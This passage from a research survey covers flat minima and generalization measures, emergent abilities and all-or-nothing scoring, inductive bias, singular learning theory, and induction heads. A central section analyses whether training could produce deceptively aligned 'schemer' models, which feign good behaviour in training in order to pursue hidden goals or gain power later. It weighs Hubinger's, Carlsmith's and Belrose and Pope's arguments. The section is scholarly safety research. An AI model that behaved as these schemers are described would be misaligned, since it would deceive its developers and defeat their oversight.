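Suppose the network should output 1 when x is 1. For positive w, the loss is ½(aw − 1)², which is zero whenever a · w = 1. Because ReLU(10z) = 10 · ReLU(z), multiplying w by 10 and dividing a by 10 leaves the output unchanged for every input. But the loss's greatest curvature in any direction, a standard measure of sharpness, is a² + w² at these minima, so it generally changes.

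| Weights | Curvature | Loss after adding 0.1 to a | Loss after raising both weights by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1, a = 1 | 2 | 0.005 | 0.022 |
| w = 10, a = 0.1 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.022 |
| w = 100, a = 0.01 | 10,000 | 50 | 0.022 |

All three networks generalize identically. Larger factors make the minimum arbitrarily sharp, and Dinh and colleagues proved that this works for ReLU networks in general. Measuring flatness by the volume of the surrounding low-loss region also fails to distinguish the minima. In the two-weight network, the points where a · w is within 1% of 1 form a strip that keeps narrowing but has infinite area, so every minimum is equally flat by this measure.

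The rescaling trick requires an activation function like ReLU, but the underlying problem arises with any activation function. If we rewrite a weight w as 10v, the network stays the same, but the curvature with respect to v is 100 times the curvature with respect to w. A statement about sharpness therefore has no definite meaning until we specify how the weights are described.

This refutes the claim that flatness, under these definitions, is enough to explain generalization. It does not show that training ever produces the strange networks in the lower rows of the table, and Dinh and colleagues accept that the minima found in practice tended to be flatter when they generalized well. In the two-weight network, gradient descent with very small steps keeps w² − a² constant, so training that starts with two small positive weights ends close to w = a = 1.

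A larger learning rate also rules out some minima. Gradient descent can settle at a minimum only if the curvature there is below 2 divided by the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1 the limit is 20, and near w = 10, a = 0.1 each step would overshoot and multiply the error by about nine. The learning rate therefore influences how sharp the final minimum can be, whether or not sharpness is related to generalization.

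The last column of the table suggests a remedy, which is to change each weight in proportion to its size. The resulting measure, called adaptive sharpness, gives all three networks the same value.

### Average success and worst-case failure

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 proposed predictors of generalization on over 10,000 image classifiers. In the main experiment they used three values for each of seven settings, including batch size, depth and dropout, giving 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. They stopped training each network at about the same training loss, then compared the networks in pairs. A measure gained a point if it was higher for the network with the larger gap between training and test accuracy, and lost a point otherwise. The average over all pairs is a rank correlation between −1 and 1.

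Comparing all pairs at once can give a measure a high score for the wrong reason. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure recording only a network's depth would score 0.36. They therefore also compared networks that differed in one setting and averaged the results over the seven settings, which lowered the depth measure's score to 0.11. On this stricter test, a sharpness measure based on Keskar's scored 0.40, and a version that scaled the changes in proportion to the weights' size scored 0.52. A count of the network's parameters scored −0.15.

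Sharpness measures did best on average, but the first one failed when only the amount of dropout changed. It scored −0.36, so the sharper networks tended to generalize better. The scaled version scored 0.15.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objects to averaging a measure's success over settings at all. Suppose a measure always predicts correctly in nine families of settings and always wrongly in a tenth. Its average success is 90%, and adding more families like the first nine would raise that average, but the measure would still be wrong every time in the tenth.

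"In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization" proposes judging a measure by the family of comparisons on which it does worst. Each family compared two configurations that differed in one setting, such as networks with two layers and otherwise identical networks with three. The researchers trained ten networks of each kind, compared all 100 pairs, and counted how often the measure was wrong about which network would generalize better. They tested 24 measures on two image datasets, making about 1.6 million comparisons in total. Every measure was wrong 100% of the time in at least one family.

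The standard is this strict because a quantity can correlate with generalization without causing it. For example, multiplying all of a linear classifier's weights by ten changes any measure based on their size but none of the classifier's answers. Such a measure may predict test error well as long as the training method keeps the two correlated, and fail as soon as something breaks that correlation. A measure that captures the cause should still predict generalization when everything else changes.

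In worst-case testing, one failure among hundreds of families can be enough to reject a measure. Dziugaite and colleagues reduced the role of chance by discarding families in which the networks' test errors hardly differed, which left only 328 of 4,000 comparisons between widths. They also don't require a measure to work everywhere, because a theory can state a limited scope. For example, one flatness measure predicted the effect of going from three layers to four but not from four to five. Almost all its failures when depth changed came from one dataset, on which the small networks overfitted badly. Worst-case testing can therefore identify the exceptions that a robust theorem needs in place of "other things equal".

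The two standards suit different purposes. An average helps someone choose among many ordinary image classifiers. A safety argument usually concerns one particular system, and a good average is little help unless that system resembles the networks used to compute the average.

### Transformers, and the influence of the training recipe

Adaptive sharpness solves the rescaling problem, but using it did not support the general claim that flatter minima generalize better. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, measured it in 56 image transformers whose test errors ranged from 22% to 37%. Its correlation with test error was close to zero or negative. Among 72 models fine-tuned from CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, the flatter ones did consistently worse on unusual kinds of images, such as sketches.

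They also examined 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies were about equally accurate on ordinary test sentences, but their error rates ranged from 45% to 95% on sentences designed to expose a reliance on shared words. Sharpness was almost useless for telling the good copies from the bad ones, with a correlation of at most 0.04. This matters for anyone who wants to use flatness as evidence that a model will behave well in unfamiliar situations, which is where these copies differed.

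In 200 smaller convolutional networks, the team found a strong correlation between sharpness and test error, but only among networks trained with the same kinds of data augmentation (altered copies of the training images). Across all 200, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether they first normalized the networks' output scores. Normalization matters because enlarging all the output scores of a classifier that has fitted its training data can lower even its adaptive sharpness. Sharpness also tended to be lower at higher learning rates, whether or not those rates helped generalization. If researchers mostly vary settings that change the randomness of training, sharpness may seem to predict generalization because it reflects those settings.

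The team used a simple linear model, in which each effective weight is the product of two trained weights, to argue that no definition of sharpness will work for all data. With suitable scaling, average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the effective weights' absolute values, and worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the largest of them. The solution (1, 0, 0, 0) is therefore flatter on average than (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4), with a sharpness of 1 against 1.6, but sharper in the worst case, with 1 against 0.4. The average-case measure is the better guide when only a few inputs matter, and the worst-case measure is better when many do, so choosing between them requires some knowledge of the data.

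More recent results are still mixed. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) compared image classifiers trained with and without weight decay, data augmentation and SAM, a training method designed to find flat minima. Under measures unaffected by rescaling, each of these additions often led to sharper minima and better generalization. They suggest that sharpness partly reflects the complexity of the function the network has learned. When they moved two classes closer together in an artificial task, the networks reached sharper minima but still classified every test example correctly.

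Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*. In a small transformer that grokked modular arithmetic, the sharpness of the last layer stayed high while the network memorized and fell when it began to generalize. Adding a penalty that pushed networks towards sharp solutions delayed generalization, even in standard image classifiers and pretrained language models that do not normally show a delay. This is some evidence of causation, but the penalty might have slowed learning for reasons other than sharpness, and Han and colleagues call flatness only "potentially necessary".

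The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Han's team compared networks over time and with or without one added penalty, whereas Mason-Williams and colleagues compared different training recipes. Among the Mason-Williams networks trained without regularization, flatter ones tended to have a smaller gap between training and test performance. This relationship weakened or reversed when the researchers combined networks from different recipes, as Andriushchenko's team had also found.

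Researchers keep proposing new definitions of sharpness. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) introduces one that does not depend on how the weights are described and reports that it predicts generalization on two image datasets. On the harder dataset, though, the relationship was inconsistent across learning rates, which would be a failure under Dziugaite's test. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) found that among GPT-2 language models trained with AdamW, those that were sharper by the classical definition had *smaller* generalization gaps.

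Other measures have similar problems. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, tracked the path norm, which adds up the strength of every route from a network's inputs to its outputs. For small training sets, switching optimizers at the same learning rate changed the norm from about 100,000 to about 0.1, although the test error barely moved. They want anyone who proposes a measure to vary the optimizer and learning rate, and to check that the measure ranks datasets by difficulty and stops changing once the network has fitted its training data.

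A measure based on how likely random weights are to fit the training data gave better results. It ranked three image datasets correctly and cannot vary with the optimizer. But it relies on an idealised network whose features never change, so it may be stable partly because it leaves out something important, as Zhang and Louis acknowledge.

A narrow version of the flat-minima claim still has reasonable support:

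*For convolutional image classifiers trained with the same augmentation and regularization, other things equal, minima that are flatter under a measure that ignores rescaling tend to generalize better.*

This describes a pattern but does not identify its cause. It also does not justify concluding that a language model will generalize well because its training ended in a flat region.

### All-or-nothing scores

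The dispute over emergent abilities is about how to score a model's answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Jason Wei and colleagues defined an ability as emergent in 2022 if smaller models do no better than chance and performance rises well above chance beyond some scale. Examples include multi-step reasoning and some kinds of translation.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the choice of score. Suppose an answer consists of ten tokens and a model gets each one right independently with probability p. The whole answer is then correct with probability p¹⁰, which rises from about 0.35 to about 0.90 when p rises from 0.9 to 0.99.

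| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.006 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

If larger models steadily make fewer mistakes per token, a graph of wrong tokens shows steady progress, while a graph of perfect answers stays near zero and then climbs steeply. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a 0.6% chance of a perfect answer on each question will more likely than not get no perfect answers on a test of 100 questions, and so appear to have no ability.

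The calculation shows that a steep rise in perfect answers does not prove a sudden change inside the models. The rise is still real, because someone who needs a ten-digit sum has no use for an answer with nine correct digits. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks sudden under a binary score and gradual under a finer one. The answer can reasonably depend on whether the aim is to explain how models learn or to know when they become useful.

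### Jumps that remain under other scores

Du and colleagues replied to Schaeffer's team by plotting performance against a model's pretraining loss instead of its size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that they found some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a threshold, even when performance is scored continuously. They therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have. The finding answers the claim that scoring explains every jump, but the new definition changes what "emergent" means, because two models of the same size can have different losses, and an ability that meets the definition need not appear suddenly as models grow.

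Loss is also an imperfect guide to ability. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites evidence that performance is largely a function of loss, but also earlier work in which models with identical loss performed differently on later tasks. That earlier work attributed the difference to flatness, so its explanation depends on a property that is difficult to measure.

Sudden changes within a single training run are easier to defend against the scoring objection. Baherwani and colleagues found a jump in the probability that Pythia models assigned to the right answer, which is a continuous score. But the jump happened during training, not between models of different sizes.

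Differences between seeds produce another kind of jump. The addition networks, for example, split into successful and unsuccessful runs. When Zhao and colleagues kept each seed fixed and increased the size of these networks, performance jumped suddenly for some seeds and improved steadily for others. A curve looked smooth while successive networks stayed in the same group and jumped when the next network was in the other group.

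Averaging over seeds can hide a jump, just as all-or-nothing scoring can create one. Suppose successful networks score 0.9, unsuccessful ones score 0.1, and the share of successes rises gradually from 20% to 80% as networks grow. The average score rises gradually from 0.26 to 0.74, even though no network scores near 0.5. A smooth average therefore does not show that individual models improve smoothly.

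### Using these results in arguments about sudden change

A steep benchmark curve is not enough to support the argument that dangerous abilities could appear abruptly. Someone who cites a jump between model sizes should show that it remains when the score gives partial credit, because the jump may only reflect how the benchmark counts answers. They should also show that it is not just chance variation between runs.

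The scoring argument does not show that dangerous abilities will arrive gradually enough for developers to notice. Many harmful acts are all-or-nothing. If breaking into a computer network takes ten successful steps, the chance of success rises as steeply as the chance of getting ten tokens right. Repeated attempts can make the danger arrive earlier, since 20 independent tries with an 11% chance of success each give about a 90% chance of at least one success.

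The argument does suggest a way to anticipate such a rise. A developer who measures each step separately can detect progress while complete successes are still rare. This works only if the developer knows which steps the task requires and can test them. Errors in the estimated success rates also grow when the rates are multiplied together. For a ten-step task, an estimate of 0.90 per step that could be off by 0.02 in either direction implies an overall success rate anywhere from 28% to 43%. Mistakes are also rarely independent, because one wrong step often spoils the next.

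Measuring flatness would not add much warning. In Han's grokking experiments, sharpness dropped when the model generalized, never before. Finer scores can't give warning of every jump either. If a large model can land in either a successful or an unsuccessful group depending on its seed, a developer who has trained only one smaller model may see no partial progress because that model landed in the unsuccessful group.

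## Whether training prefers simple solutions, and what that implies for deceptive models

Many networks can fit the same training data but behave differently on new inputs. Inductive bias is a learning method's tendency to pick some of these solutions over others. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) gives the example of a network that learns to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape fit the training data equally well, but when tested on shapes with the colours swapped, the network consistently sorts by colour.

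The same question arises for a schemer, or deceptively aligned model, which understands how its developers are training it and performs well so that it can gain power or pursue some other goal later. During training it behaves like an honest model, so both fit the training data equally well. Arguments about which one training would produce therefore depend on inductive bias, and people on both sides cite small-network experiments as evidence.

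### How training might produce a schemer

Hubinger assumes that training will eventually be demanding enough that a model must fully understand what its developers want in order to do well. Three types of model could then do equally well:

- An internally aligned model has the developers' goal built into it.
- A corrigibly aligned model aims at whatever the developers want, and uses its knowledge of the world to find out what that is.
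- A deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal, and behaves well only to get through training.

Which type is most likely depends partly on path dependence, which is how much early events in training determine the final result. If path dependence is low, similar training runs all reach much the same solution. Hubinger assumes that this solution is simple, and divides a model into its knowledge of the world, its method of planning and its goal. All three types of model need similar knowledge and planning, so the comparison depends on the goal. An internally aligned model's goal has to specify everything the developers want, and a corrigibly aligned model's goal has to specify how to find out what they want. A deceptive model can have any long-term goal, so its goal can be very simple, such as collecting gold coins. Its disadvantage is that it is slower, because it needs extra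 reasoning to work out that good behaviour serves its goal.

If path dependence is high, the order of events matters more than simplicity. A model first learns rough proxies for the training goal, such as moving right in a game where the coin is always at the right edge. Meanwhile it learns about the world, until it has more information about what the developers want than its proxies reflect. Gradient descent could correct the proxies one by one, or it could make a proxy long-term, so that the model pursues coins indefinitely and therefore has a reason to do whatever training rewards. Hubinger thinks the second change is much shorter. It would also be stable, since the content of the goal would no longer affect the model's performance.

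Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, weighs similar considerations and is less pessimistic. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, understands its situation and was trained by standard methods. He gives little weight to simplicity, because the extra reasoning that scheming requires probably hurts performance more than a simpler goal helps it. He takes arguments about the path of training more seriously, but raises a difficulty for Hubinger's version. Gradient descent changes the weights in tiny steps, each of which has to improve performance, and it is not clear that a model partway to caring about coins forever would perform any better than one that had not started to change.

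### The counting argument and its parody

Carlsmith also discusses a counting argument. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward, whereas a schemer can get it with almost any long-term goal. There are more possible schemers than non-schemers, so other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers the looser claim that, because there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, the possibility deserves substantial weight.

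Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody in which the same reasoning implies that neural networks should always memorize their training data and fail on everything else, because far more functions do that than generalize. In one experiment they cite, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples and generalized to new problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. A function that fits the training examples can give any of those sums for each of the other 99,999,008 pairs, so almost all such functions are useless on new problems.

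Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. Belrose and Pope cite work in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on held-out examples and found networks that were nearly perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new data. Many were close, in the space of weights, to the networks that ordinary training finds. Ordinary training therefore does not pick at random among the functions that fit.

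The counting argument relies on the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The principle's results depend on how one lists the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random from anywhere in the circle. Similarly, the proportion of dangerous AI systems depends on whether one counts goals, behaviours or weight settings.

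Defenders of the counting argument replied that one should count settings of the weights, not functions. Suppose that 100 bits describe a network completely. A general rule for addition might fix 40 of them and leave 60 free, which gives 2⁶⁰ networks that use the rule. A table of memorized answers might fix 90 bits and leave 10 free, which gives 2¹⁰ networks. Networks that use the rule are then about 10¹⁵ times as common as networks that use the table, so this way of counting correctly predicts that networks generalize. It is also equivalent to favoring simpler solutions, because a solution that fixes fewer bits leaves more free.

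This is a good answer to the parody, but it leaves the conclusion about schemers open. Suppose an honest model needs 40 bits to specify its goal. A schemer can leave its goal to chance, but needs 25 bits for the extra reasoning. Schemers then outnumber honest models by about 33,000 (2¹⁵) to 1. If the extra reasoning needs 50 bits instead, honest models outnumber schemers by about 1,000 to 1. Nobody has measured either quantity in a real model. The calculation also assumes that a model stores its goal separately from everything else, which Belrose and Pope reject. They think goals are mostly a way of describing patterns in behaviour.

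Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. To justify a number this low, they need evidence that training works against schemers as well as a refutation of the counting argument. They offer two main reasons to think it does. The first is that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning difficult. This is less convincing for language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The second is that networks favour low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues. But ordinary language tasks also require sensitivity to small changes, since adding "not" to a question can reverse the correct answer.

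### Networks with random weights

The main experimental evidence that networks favour simple functions comes from untrained networks. The smallest example has two inputs, each −1 or 1, and outputs the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The weight with the larger absolute value determines the sign, so the output always copies or reverses that weight's input. There are 16 possible functions from two such inputs to an output of −1 or 1. If the weights come from the same bell curve centred on zero, four of these functions each have probability 1/4 and the other twelve never occur.

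In 2018 Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis ran a larger version of this experiment, using networks with seven binary inputs. Seven inputs have 128 possible patterns, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. Some functions came up again and again, whereas if all of them were equally likely, even billions of random draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. The repeated functions tended to be simple, as measured by how far a compression algorithm could shorten the list of a function's 128 outputs.

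A result called the Levin bound seems to explain this. As Carlsmith summarizes it, the probability that random weights produce a function f is at most about

2^(−K(f) + c)

Here K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f, and c is a constant that does not depend on f. Every 10 extra bits of program length lower the bound by a factor of about 1,000. Carlsmith suspects that the bound is nearly trivial, because anything a known random process often produces has a short description in terms of that process. The experiments are more informative because they measure simplicity with a compression algorithm, which does not use the network's own probabilities.

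Random draws matter here mainly if training produces similar functions. To test this, Chris Mingard and colleagues in 2020 compared the probability that training produces a given function with the probability of getting that function from random weights, counting only the draws that fit the training data. Hubinger describes the two probabilities as fairly similar and treats this as evidence for low path dependence. If the similarity holds in general, gradient descent is mainly a fast way to find what random drawing would eventually have found, and most of the inductive bias is present before training starts.

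In a 2025 paper, Mingard and colleagues showed that the strength of this preference matters. There are about 2ᴷ functions of complexity K. If each has a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity has the same total probability. If the probability falls only as 2^(−K/2), the functions at K = 20 are together about 1,000 times as likely as those at K = 0. The team found that the probability falls roughly as 2⁻ᴷ in ordinary networks. When they weakened the preference by giving tanh networks much larger random weights, the networks generalized worse on simple tasks.

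These findings count strongly against the version of the counting argument that treats all functions as equally likely. However, they concern small networks and yes-or-no functions, and trained and random networks agree only approximately. A rare outcome could be much more likely in trained networks than in random ones, or the reverse, with little effect on the overall match.

### Activation functions and the size of the weights

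The 2025 experiment suggests that a preference for simplicity is not a general property of neural networks. In 2024, Damien Teney and colleagues showed this more broadly in untrained networks, where they found that the preference depends on components such as ReLU, shortcut connections between layers and layer normalization. With other components, they could build networks that favour functions of almost any complexity.

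Larger weights make a network's function more complex with some activation functions but not with others. For a single neuron whose input x runs from 0 to 10, a sine activation gives the output sin(wx), which changes sign 3 times if w is 1 and 31 times if w is 10. With ReLU, the output is a straight line for any positive w, and a larger weight only makes it steeper. Teney's team likewise found that ReLU networks stayed biased towards simple functions when the weights grew, whereas networks with activation functions such as tanh or sine moved towards more complex ones.

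In 2025 Teney and colleagues studied whether a preference for simple solutions is always useful by learning a new activation function for each task. On image tasks, the best functions they found were nearly the same as ReLU and GELU. On several other kinds of task, including tables of data and the arithmetic problems that produce grokking, the best functions favoured more complex solutions. A preference for simplicity therefore helps on tasks that are simple in the same sense, but can hinder learning on others.

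The finding is still relevant to language models despite this dependence. Most of them use smooth relatives of ReLU, together with shortcut connections and normalization, and Teney's team found that transformers inherit the biases of these components. The transfer premise is therefore fairly well supported for the claim that an untrained transformer tends to compute functions that vary slowly, but much less so for claims about which goals a trained one will have. Saying only that neural networks prefer simplicity also omits the conditions under which they do.

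### Runs that differ only in seed

As evidence for high path dependence, Hubinger cites experiments in which the same training procedure gave different results. In one, Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT in 2019 to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer and the random order of the training examples. Their accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8% on ordinary test sentences, but from 0% to 66% on sentences that swapped subject and object. A copy that failed might conclude from "the doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor.

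Models with similar ordinary scores generalized very differently, as did the BERT copies that Andriushchenko's team tested. This is only weak evidence for path dependence, because results would also vary from run to run if networks were drawn at random from those that fit the data. If 30% of those networks handle swapped sentences correctly, about 30% of independent draws will too. A better test would save several partly trained models and continue training each one many times with different seeds. If copies from the same saved model generalized alike, and copies from different saved models did not, the early part of training would have determined the outcome.

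Hubinger cites grokking as evidence of low path dependence, because the network seems to converge on exactly the right algorithm whatever it did earlier. But networks that all answer correctly do not always use the same algorithm. Zhong and colleagues found two algorithms, the Clock and the Pizza, in networks that added perfectly, and the internal representations in Chughtai's card-shuffling networks varied with the random seed. Hubinger's three types of model give identical answers throughout training and differ only in why they give them. Convergence on the same answers therefore does not show that training would always produce the same type.

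Hubinger leans slightly towards low path dependence but thinks high path dependence is also possible, with a continuum between them. Path dependence may also differ between properties of the same model. The BERT copies had almost identical ordinary accuracy but performed very differently on swapped sentences. Similarly, a model's motives could depend on the path training took even if its abilities did not.

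### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which Hoogland favours, offers a more precise account of simplicity. Its free energy formula,

F ≈ nL + λ log n

weighs a region's loss L against its complexity λ, called the learning coefficient, as the number of examples n grows. In Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, gives a simple case for which λ is easy to calculate. If the loss near a solution is a sum of d squares, λ is d/2. Suppose a network has ten weights and its loss is x₁² + … + x₈². Two of the weights can change without affecting the loss, and λ is 4. A solution is simple in this sense if many changes to the weights make no difference.

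Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply this to alignment. Suppose that one solution is simple but misaligned and another is complex but aligned. Even if the aligned solution has the lowest possible loss, the simple one can be more probable until there is enough data. Let the simple solution's loss be higher by 0.001 and its λ lower by 50, which in Murfet's example would mean 100 fewer weights that matter. It is preferred as long as

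n / log n < 50 / 0.001 = 50,000

which holds until n is about 670,000.

| Training examples | Cost of the higher loss, 0.001 × n | Saving from the lower λ, 50 × log n | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 576 | Simple |
| 650,000 | 650 | 669 | Simple |
| 690,000 | 690 | 672 | Complex |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 691 | Complex |

The odds are e raised to the difference between the two middle columns, so the switch is abrupt. The simple solution is favoured by about 200 million to one at 650,000 examples, but the complex one is favoured by about 50 million to one at 690,000.

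The same numbers would hardly matter at the scale of a language model. If each token of a trillion-token dataset counts as one example, a λ lower by 50 offsets a loss difference of only about one billionth. Offsetting a difference of 0.001 would require a λ lower by about 36 million. A network with hundreds of billions of weights might contain differences that large, but the argument depends on measuring them.

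The argument also fits some kinds of misalignment better than others. It works best for a shortcut that fails on a few training examples, because more data eventually favours the better solution. A successful schemer makes no such mistakes. If its loss equals that of an honest model, the nL terms cancel and only λ matters. A difference of 5 in λ then gives odds of about 10³⁰ to one in favour of the model with the lower λ after a million examples. More data of the same kind makes the odds more extreme, so the theory implies that more data alone would not remove a preference for schemers, if there were one. But we can't tell from the theory whether a schemer or an honest model has the lower λ.

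### The gap between the theory and real training

The formula describes Bayesian learning, an idealised process that assigns probabilities to all possible settings of the weights at once. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent may not end at the most probable weights. To connect the two, they suppose that later steps of training behave like Bayesian learning with more data.

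They cite an experiment by Liam Carroll and colleagues that supports this. Small transformers trained to solve regression problems from examples in their input first approached a general solution with a low estimated λ, then moved to a memorizing solution with a higher one. This matches the predicted order from simple to complex. But the simple solution was the one that generalized, so the experiment does not show that simplicity leads to misalignment.

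In the interview with Filan, Murfet says the step from Bayesian learning to gradient descent has no rigorous justification yet. Murfet's team found four or five distinct stages in the training of language models with about 3 million parameters, and most of these stages were not visible in the loss curve. Murfet considers this a reason to expect something similar in larger models, but says it is still unclear whether the theory's predictions apply to very large ones.

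A further criticism applies even to Bayesian learning. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, an essay otherwise favorable to this research, points out that for a network of fixed size, the formula is accurate only with a very large amount of data. In the worst case, the amount needed grows exponentially with some power of the number of weights. If it were 2 to the power of the number of weights, a network with just 1,000 weights would need about 10³⁰¹ examples. The essay acknowledges that the worst case may not be typical, so it also discusses two problems on which it finds that the formula fails.

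The first is learning to write a large matrix as the product of two others. The difficulty depends on the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions. The formula works if some singular values are exactly zero and the number of training examples, n, is much larger than 1/s², where s is the smallest nonzero singular value. In real networks, most singular values shrink gradually. If the i-th value is 1/√i, then 1/s² equals i, so with 10,000 examples the values around the 10,000th are neither clearly zero nor large enough to treat as nonzero. The formula then fails to predict even how fast the free energy grows.

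The second problem is modular addition with squared error. Another theory, designed for networks with many neurons, correctly predicts the results of Bayesian learning in this case. It implies that each neuron behaves like a random draw from a common distribution. This contradicts singular learning theory's assumption that the free energy comes from the region around a single special solution.

The essay still values many of the field's measurements, including estimates of λ, but objects to treating them as confirmation of the formula. This objection seems reasonable, and it means that calculations like the one with 670,000 examples can show how a preference might switch but cannot predict when it will switch in a real model. Hoogland's case for a theory that applies beyond tested conditions depends on making such predictions possible.

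### Different meanings of "simple"

The experiments and the arguments about schemers use the word "simple" for several different properties.

| What makes something simple | What the measure describes | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| A list of its outputs compresses well | A function on a small set of inputs | Valle-Pérez, Mingard |
| Its outputs change little when the inputs change | A function | Belrose and Pope, Teney |
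| The code needed to write it down is short | An algorithm | Hubinger |
| It uses few of the network's parameters | An algorithm inside a network | Carlsmith |
| Many changes to the weights leave the loss the same | A region of weights | Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues |

These measures can disagree. A program that checks whether a list of 100 bits contains an odd number of ones is very short, but changing any single bit reverses its answer. The function is therefore simple by Hubinger's measure but as complex as possible by Belrose and Pope's. A rule such as "behave well until there is a chance to escape" may be similar, since it takes few words to state but makes behaviour depend on a small cue. Evidence that networks favour slowly varying functions could then count against schemers even if schemers had the shorter code.

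Carlsmith also warns against calling a solution simple just because training is likely to produce it. That would make the claim that training favours simple solutions true by definition, and therefore useless for predicting whether training will produce a schemer.

The size of the advantage is equally hard to judge. On Hubinger's account, every type of model has to understand what the developers want, so a schemer must also represent concepts like honesty. It saves only on the extra machinery that makes a particular concept a goal. Carlsmith estimates this saving by imagining a model with 2⁵⁰ concepts, any of which a 50-bit label can pick out. At one parameter per bit, a schemer would save at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

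A saving of 50 bits is negligible if simplicity matters because it frees parameters for other work, which is the explanation Carlsmith finds most convincing. But if training resembled drawing solutions at random with probabilities proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, where K is a solution's complexity in bits, the same saving would make a solution about 10¹⁵ times as likely. The schemer's extra reasoning would then matter just as much, and could easily require more than 50 bits. The same estimate can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on how training favours simplicity and on how many bits the extra reasoning requires, which nobody has measured.

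The small-network experiments don't fill this gap because they compare functions with different outputs, whereas Hubinger compares models that give the same outputs in training for different internal reasons. A more relevant toy experiment would use a task that two known algorithms solve identically on the training data, one with a simpler goal and the other with less reasoning. Researchers could then count how often training produces each algorithm and see whether the result changes with the activation function, the size of the starting weights and the seed.

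Such an experiment would test only the arguments from simplicity. Carlsmith's more serious worry is that a model might acquire a long-term goal by accident and start to scheme once it understands that developers are training it. This could happen whether or not schemers are simple. It depends on which goals training produces and when the model gains that understanding, and the experiments with random weights and with seeds measured neither.

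## Small-scale results tested in large language models

Researchers have tested a few findings from small networks in language models with billions of parameters. These tests are informative only if the small and large studies measured the same thing, which is doubtful for compression in OLMo2 and for grokking during pretraining. Four other findings allow a better comparison, and they concern a copying mechanism called the induction head, the failures that can ruin a large training run, the timing of weight decay, and superposition (the idea that networks store more concepts than they have neurons).

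### Induction heads

A transformer's attention layers are made up of heads, each of which draws information from certain earlier tokens. An induction head continues patterns that have already occurred in the text. If a story mentions "Captain Varga" and the word "Captain" appears again, the head locates what followed the earlier "Captain" and raises the probability of "Varga". The induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that records, at each position, which token came just before. An ordinary one-layer transformer has no earlier layer, so it cannot form an induction head.

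Olsson and colleagues found that in-context learning improved suddenly during training, at the same time as induction heads formed. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The timing is only a correlation, but they also ran experiments on small models. When they changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form, the improvement came earlier, and even one-layer models showed it. When they removed the heads from trained small models, in-context learning fell sharply.

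"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" grades its own evidence for two claims, that induction heads contribute some of a model's in-context learning and that they contribute most of it. For small models with only attention layers, it rates the evidence for both claims as strong and causal. For small models that also have MLP layers (blocks of ordinary neurons between the attention layers), it rates the evidence that the heads contribute most as causal but only medium in strength. For large models, it rates the evidence for both claims as medium and mainly correlational. The paper argues that because its measurements change smoothly from small models to large ones, the simplest explanation is that the same mechanism is at work in all of them.

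In 2025 Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 language models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. The output of a function vector head encodes the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as giving a word's opposite. They removed heads of each kind and measured how well the models could still learn a task from a few examples. Performance depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in the larger models. Many of these heads had been induction heads earlier in training.

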